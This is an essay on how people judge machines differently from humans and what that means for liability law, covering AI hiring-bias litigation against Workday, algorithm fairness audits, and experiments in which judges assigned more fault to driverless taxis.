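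According to the Justice Department, employers need to show only that a hiring practice is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose. People who bring claims must show that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce it. Both could be difficult for a rejected applicant who can't examine the software.

The opinion changes how the government enforces the law, but National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it neither amends Title VII nor ends private claims or claims under state law. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) calls the Justice Department's commentary erroneous and non-binding. By October the EEOC had submitted for White House review a proposal to rescind its guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC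 Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. Hidalgo's description of US law therefore still partly fits the statute but no longer fits federal policy.

### Can a developer be liable? The Workday case

Hidalgo infers from *Griggs* that the people who create a biased algorithm may be liable even if they intended no harm. That doesn't follow directly, because Duke Power was an employer and Title VII mainly regulates employers, employment agencies and unions. A federal court in California is considering whether a software company can be liable in *Mobley v. Workday*.

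Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening algorithm discriminated against him, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

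Workday's defence shows the problem of dividing responsibility in practice. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company asked the court on November 10 to break up the age collective and reject wider group claims. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features, each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday is liable.

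The age claim falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, so the Justice Department's opinion on Title VII doesn't directly affect it. If Workday loses, Hidalgo's prediction about developers will look sound, at least for companies that help employers screen applicants. If it wins because employers made the decisions, applicants may have to sue each employer separately.

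### Certifying algorithms

Hidalgo also says that judging discrimination by outcomes is opening a market for auditors who certify that algorithms are unbiased. An auditor would first have to choose a definition of fairness, and the book explains why that is hard. Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 applicants, A and B, in which 40 people in A and 20 in B would repay a loan. If the lender approves 20 people in each group, all of whom would repay, the approval rates are equal, but it turns away 20 people in A who would also have repaid. If it approves everyone who would repay, it makes no false rejections, but group A gets twice as many loans. It could meet both standards by approving 40 people in each group, including everyone who would repay, but it would then lend to 20 people in B who would not repay and to no such people in A, which violates a third definition of fairness, equal rates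 of false acceptance.

A technical solution to unequal outcomes may also be illegal. The book describes research on university admissions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that a model that used race explicitly gave the fairest and most accurate results. Developers could then set different thresholds for different groups. In employment, however, the 1991 act forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on job-related tests because of race. An employer that corrected an unequal outcome this way could face a claim of intentional discrimination.

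Regulation already creates some demand for audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias each year, though it doesn't require any particular result. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. But the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit, and employers that don't expect a penalty have less reason to pay for an audit.

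Federal and state policy now affect this market in opposite ways. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. A Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, which gives them a reason to check the software before relying on it.

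## Should the law follow these judgments or correct for them

Lawmakers could treat the public's harsher view of machine accidents as a guide to who should pay, or as a bias that should not influence courts. Hidalgo has not chosen between these options, though he leans towards the second in some of his remarks.

### Hidalgo's own position

Hidalgo and colleagues call their book "strictly positive", meaning it describes how people judge machines, not how they should. They hope such facts will help others choose which moral questions to work on, but they deny that the facts are themselves a moral guide. They leave the ethical and legal implications to future research.

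Hidalgo told City Journal that he wanted people to understand how and why they judge humans and machines differently, but wasn't asking them to judge the two equally. Without that understanding, he said, they judge machines "without the necessary self-criticism". In the Scientific American essay, he complained that people tend to compare AI with perfection instead of with a human who does the same thing with the same result. He also accepted that outrage at AI is often justified, citing wrongful arrests and biased predictions of reoffending.

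These remarks, and his worry that people will reject useful machines, suggest that he thinks some of the difference in judgment is a mistake, but they aren't a legal proposal. Someone who compares a driverless car fairly with a human driver might still want different liability rules for the two.

The book comes closest to a recommendation when it discusses governments. The sociologist Max Weber compared bureaucracies to machines because they run on fixed rules, a strict hierarchy and a division of labour. Hidalgo and colleagues observe that people nevertheless judge a government by the intentions they attribute to its leader, so the same policy can look honest to supporters and suspicious to opponents. An inefficient government with a charismatic leader may therefore beat an efficient one at elections. They suggest that people might begin to judge governments by outcomes if democracy became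 more direct or digital. This could be beneficial if people could agree on the outcomes they want and measure them accurately.

Hidalgo has no experiment on this, and judging by outcomes also has a weakness, because outcomes depend partly on luck. In the tsunami scenario, someone who looked only at results would praise the decision to try to save everyone if it succeeded and condemn the same decision if it failed. In negligence cases, courts try to avoid this by asking whether a decision was reasonable when the defendant made it.

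Hidalgo's later interviews add little about regulation. In *We have to wait for the AI bubble to deflate* (2024), an interview for the Budapest University of Technology and Economics (BME), he called the existential risk of AI "blown out of proportion". When the interviewer asked which principles driverless cars should follow in an emergency, he asked in return whether a system should follow the leader's principles or the population's and, if the population's, how to estimate and combine them. He thinks people can keep improving their answers but will never reach a complete solution. *Revolutionizing Politics*, an episode of the podcast Meyerside Chats, covers his idea of an "augmented democracy" that uses AI agents. His interview with Thought Economics about his 2025 book, *The Infinite Alphabet*, covers how knowledge grows and spreads but doesn't discuss AI liability.

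### A prescription from a reviewer

Manh-Tung Ho, who reviewed the book for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, draws a firmer lesson. Ho notes that the book only describes judgments, but writes that its findings "clearly imply" that, to get the most benefit from AI, people should rely less on intention when they judge whether an act was moral.

The findings justify giving intention less weight only if the right aim is to maximise the benefits of AI, which Ho assumes. The remedy also fits the problem poorly. People already give intention less weight when they judge machines, so the change would mostly affect how they judge each other. For example, they would be less willing to excuse a driver who swerved to avoid a tree. That would narrow the gap between judgments of people and machines, but so would giving a driverless car some of the leniency people give the driver, which would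 not require blaming a blameless person.

Ho's evidence that driverless cars could save many lives was thin as well. The review cites 65,000 miles of driving by Waymo, but American drivers cover tens of millions of miles for each death, so that distance is too short to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's growth since then should have produced much better evidence.

### The swerving car under two liability rules

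Hidalgo never applies liability law to the scenario in which a supermarket chain's vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. Doing so shows what lawmakers would have to decide. Suppose the pedestrian's losses come to $200,000.

Under negligence, if a person was driving, a court would ask how a reasonable driver would have reacted in a sudden emergency. Unless the driver had made a mistake, such as going too fast for the wind, the chain would probably owe nothing. If software was driving, the court would examine the companies behind it, asking whether the manufacturer had tested the car in strong winds and whether the chain had a reason to keep it off the road that day. If both took reasonable care, the pedestrian would again get nothing.

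A strict liability rule broader than the one for defective products could make companies pay for any injury their vehicles cause. The chain would then owe $200,000 whoever was driving.

Participants in the book's experiments tended to excuse human drivers but not driverless cars. They rated how wrong the act was, and nobody asked them who should pay. If the law followed their reactions anyway, it would apply negligence to drivers and strict liability to driverless cars.

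That mixed rule could discourage the safer vehicle. Suppose the chain's drivers would injure 100 pedestrians over several years, 25 of them through carelessness, while driverless cars would injure 60, 15 of them through a company's carelessness. If each injury costs $200,000 and the chain bears the whole cost of liability, it would pay:

| Rule | With drivers | With driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
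| Negligence for both | $5 million | $3 million |
| Strict liability for both | $20 million | $12 million |
| Negligence for drivers, strict liability for driverless cars | $5 million | $12 million |

Under either uniform rule, the chain saves money by choosing driverless cars, which injure fewer people, but under the mixed rule it saves money by keeping its drivers. The mixed rule has one advantage over negligence for both, since all 60 people injured by driverless cars would receive compensation instead of 15.

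### The case for correcting

The legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues in *Robophobia* that the law should reduce bias against machines because the bias harms people, whether or not machines deserve fair treatment. Woods would judge an algorithm by whether it does a job better than the current method, not by whether it has flaws. In several studies, patients preferred a human doctor even when researchers told them the human was less effective. One study suggested that driverless cars would have to be 90 percent safer than human drivers before people accepted them.

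Woods's main driving example is less convincing. Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but announced no policy change in response to the 1,010 people who died that year in crashes with human drivers. Uber's test cars had driven a tiny fraction of the miles that Arizona's drivers had, so the totals don't show that the governor treated a safer technology more harshly. The argument is stronger in medicine, where researchers can give the same cases to doctors and algorithms. Even there, Woods accepts that some patients may benefit from a doctor's warmth, and that people sometimes rely on machines too much.

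*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) provides the best evidence that this bias reaches the courts. It reports two experiments with 967 judges, most of them from US state courts, who took part while attending judicial education conferences.

In the first experiment, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled either a human driver's eyes or a driverless taxi's sensors. The judges also read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates. On average, they assigned the taxi 52 percent of the fault when it was driverless and 43 percent when it had a human driver.

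Those nine points could decide a case, because in the states where these judges worked, an injured person who is more than half at fault gets nothing. If the pedestrian lost $100,000, a judge who put 52 percent of the fault on the taxi would award her $52,000, while a judge who put 43 percent on it would award nothing. In the experiment, 67 percent of judges would have let her recover something from the driverless taxi's owner, compared with 51 percent when a person was driving.

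In the second experiment, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and 436 judges had to decide only how much to award for pain and suffering. About a fifth gave no figure. The rest awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi was driverless and $256,000 when it had a driver, but the median was $100,000 in both conditions. The difference was clearest among the lowest awards, with 13 percent of judges awarding nothing when the taxi had a driver and 6 percent when it was driverless.

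The judges could perhaps defend the first result. A driver's mistake may take only a moment, whereas a driverless car's may reflect months of poor testing by engineers. The second result is harder to defend, because the injury and the defendant stayed the same. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have wanted to punish the company, or may have imagined that the driverless taxi hit the pedestrian at a higher speed because it didn't brake. Both experiments used short written cases without the evidence and argument of a trial, so the gap in real cases could be larger or smaller.

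Bias could also enter before a judge sees the case. If injured people are more willing to sue when software was driving, driverless cars will face more claims and be more expensive to insure, even under a neutral negligence rule.

### The case for following

The law review article *Just Strict Liability* gives a reason, independent of public opinion, to treat driverless cars more strictly. It starts from a puzzle about tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. If tort law exists to put wrongs right, it is unclear why people who acted reasonably should have to pay for harm they caused.

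The article argues that people owe one another care, which involves noticing others, understanding the situation and adjusting in time to avoid hurting them. A driver can do this for a pedestrian, though drivers sometimes fail. A company that sends out a driverless car has handed the task to something that cannot care about anyone. According to the article, this wrongs the pedestrian even if the car is safe on average, so the company should pay for any injury, even without proof that it was careless. The same reasoning would explain why courts have long imposed strict liability for blasting with explosives. When software only assists a driver who stays in control, the article recommends liability only for negligence. Together, these proposals form the mixed rule from the supermarket example.

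A pedestrian might reasonably prefer a car that injures fewer people to a driver who is capable of caring. If the chain chose driverless cars because they would prevent 40 injuries, it would be odd to accuse it of treating pedestrians as unworthy of care. The comparison with explosives is also imperfect, because a driverless car can detect a pedestrian and brake. The theory also seems to cover automatic lifts, since they replaced human operators. Strict liability may still be fair because a company can insure against accidents and spread the cost among its customers more easily than an injured pedestrian can, though that argument applies equally to a company with human drivers.

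Another argument for following public judgments is that the law needs public support. Juries exist partly to bring the community's standards into court, and people may trust courts less if verdicts regularly strike them as wrong. They might also accept driverless cars more readily if they knew that anyone the cars injured would be compensated.

Hidalgo's experiments are a poor guide to what the public would want from the law because his team deliberately measured people's first reactions, before they had thought about the risks and benefits of AI. People might choose a different rule after hearing that their first choice could lead to more injuries.

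It is also unclear whose judgments the law should follow. In the book, differences between demographic groups were small, usually about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Politics mattered more among judges. In the damages experiment, Republican judges awarded an average of $365,000 against the driverless taxi and $172,000 against the taxi with a driver, while Democratic judges awarded $430,000 and $409,000.

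### When people blame the human more

A correction that always favoured machines would make some verdicts less fair, because people sometimes blame the human too much. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants blamed the machine less when it shared control of a car with a human and both made a mistake.

In some research, people blamed drivers more than autonomous vehicles. The book argues that this need not conflict with Hidalgo's results, because outside events caused the accidents in his scenarios. Another explanation, from Rachlinski and Wistrich, is that people may think the automated system is the better driver, and so blame a human who overrides it or fails to use it properly.

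In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied how people assign fault when a machine hands control to a person shortly before something goes wrong. One set of experiments involved a car accident, and another involved a racially biased bail decision that a person made with an algorithm's help. Participants put most of the fault on the person, even when the person had almost no chance of preventing the harm. When one human handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally. They also assigned more fault to agents they thought had more moral capacity.

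Avery and Woods draw opposite lessons from the 2018 Uber crash. Woods describes an overreaction to a machine. Avery points out that the system handed control to the safety driver at the last second, and that a grand jury then indicted her for negligent homicide. She had been looking down before the crash, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The public and the authorities could therefore be too hard on both driverless cars in general and the person in the car.

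*Just Strict Liability* proposes applying negligence whenever a human keeps control, but Avery found that people blame the human too readily in those cases. Under this proposal, a company might also reduce its liability by keeping a person nominally in charge.

### Error or value

Woods treats the difference in judgment mainly as an error, while *Just Strict Liability* defends different rules as a matter of justice. One way to tell an error from a value is to see whether people change their minds when they know more. Avery found that teaching people about handoffs might partly correct their tendency to blame the human, which suggests that some of this tendency comes from misunderstanding.

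Other differences remain even when people have more information. Judges assigned more fault to the driverless taxi even though they had read that accident rates were similar. In Wilson and colleagues' study, seeing the human and machine versions side by side also made little difference.

But prejudices can also persist when people have more information. In the fault experiment, some judges read that the taxi driver was named Brad, and others that the driver was named Bonnie. Sixty percent of those who read about Bonnie assigned her at least half of the fault, compared with 43 percent for Brad. Hidalgo's Scientific American essay describes a study in which people reacted more strongly to a student throwing a bottle at a protest if the student belonged to a political movement they opposed. Courts should not copy either reaction, however common it is.

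A difference in judgment therefore also needs a reason that people can defend openly. The higher damages for the driverless taxi fail this test, because compensation should depend on the injury. Stricter liability for companies that remove the driver might pass it, if voters heard the arguments and accepted that safer cars could arrive more slowly. A legislature could adopt that rule while judges still tried to award equal damages for equal injuries. Avery suggests jury instructions as one way to correct bias, but says the effect of educating people needs more research.

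### Whether the difference will last

Rachlinski and Wistrich think the effects they found might be temporary, because some biases against driverless cars could fade as AI becomes more common. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that the difference between how people judge machines and humans could shrink, because people judged the two more similarly when the machines seemed able to plan and act. If it did shrink, people might excuse machines' accidents more readily, but also condemn machines more when they seemed to cause harm on purpose.

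The experiment varied how researchers described a machine and didn't track people's attitudes over time. It also raises a problem for courts, because a company's advertising could affect how jurors judge its product. Jurors might give a car more of the leniency people show humans if the company advertises it as an independent driver rather than as a tool.

Distrust of new methods has faded in some cases and lasted in others. Hidalgo notes in the World Economic Forum essay that people once condemned printing as satanic, and that fear has gone. But the psychologist Paul Meehl argued in the 1950s that statistical predictions were often better than doctors' intuitions, and Woods reports that doctors still prefer their intuitions seventy years later.

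Attitudes can also change quickly. At the end of Hidalgo's survey, participants who had read about machines were more likely to say they were worried about AI than those who had read about people, probably because most of the stories described something going wrong, though both groups were equally hopeful. If seven or eight short stories can make people more worried, a series of well-publicised accidents probably can too. A statute that assumed a fixed amount of bias could soon be out of date, whereas courts could revise jury instructions as the evidence changed.
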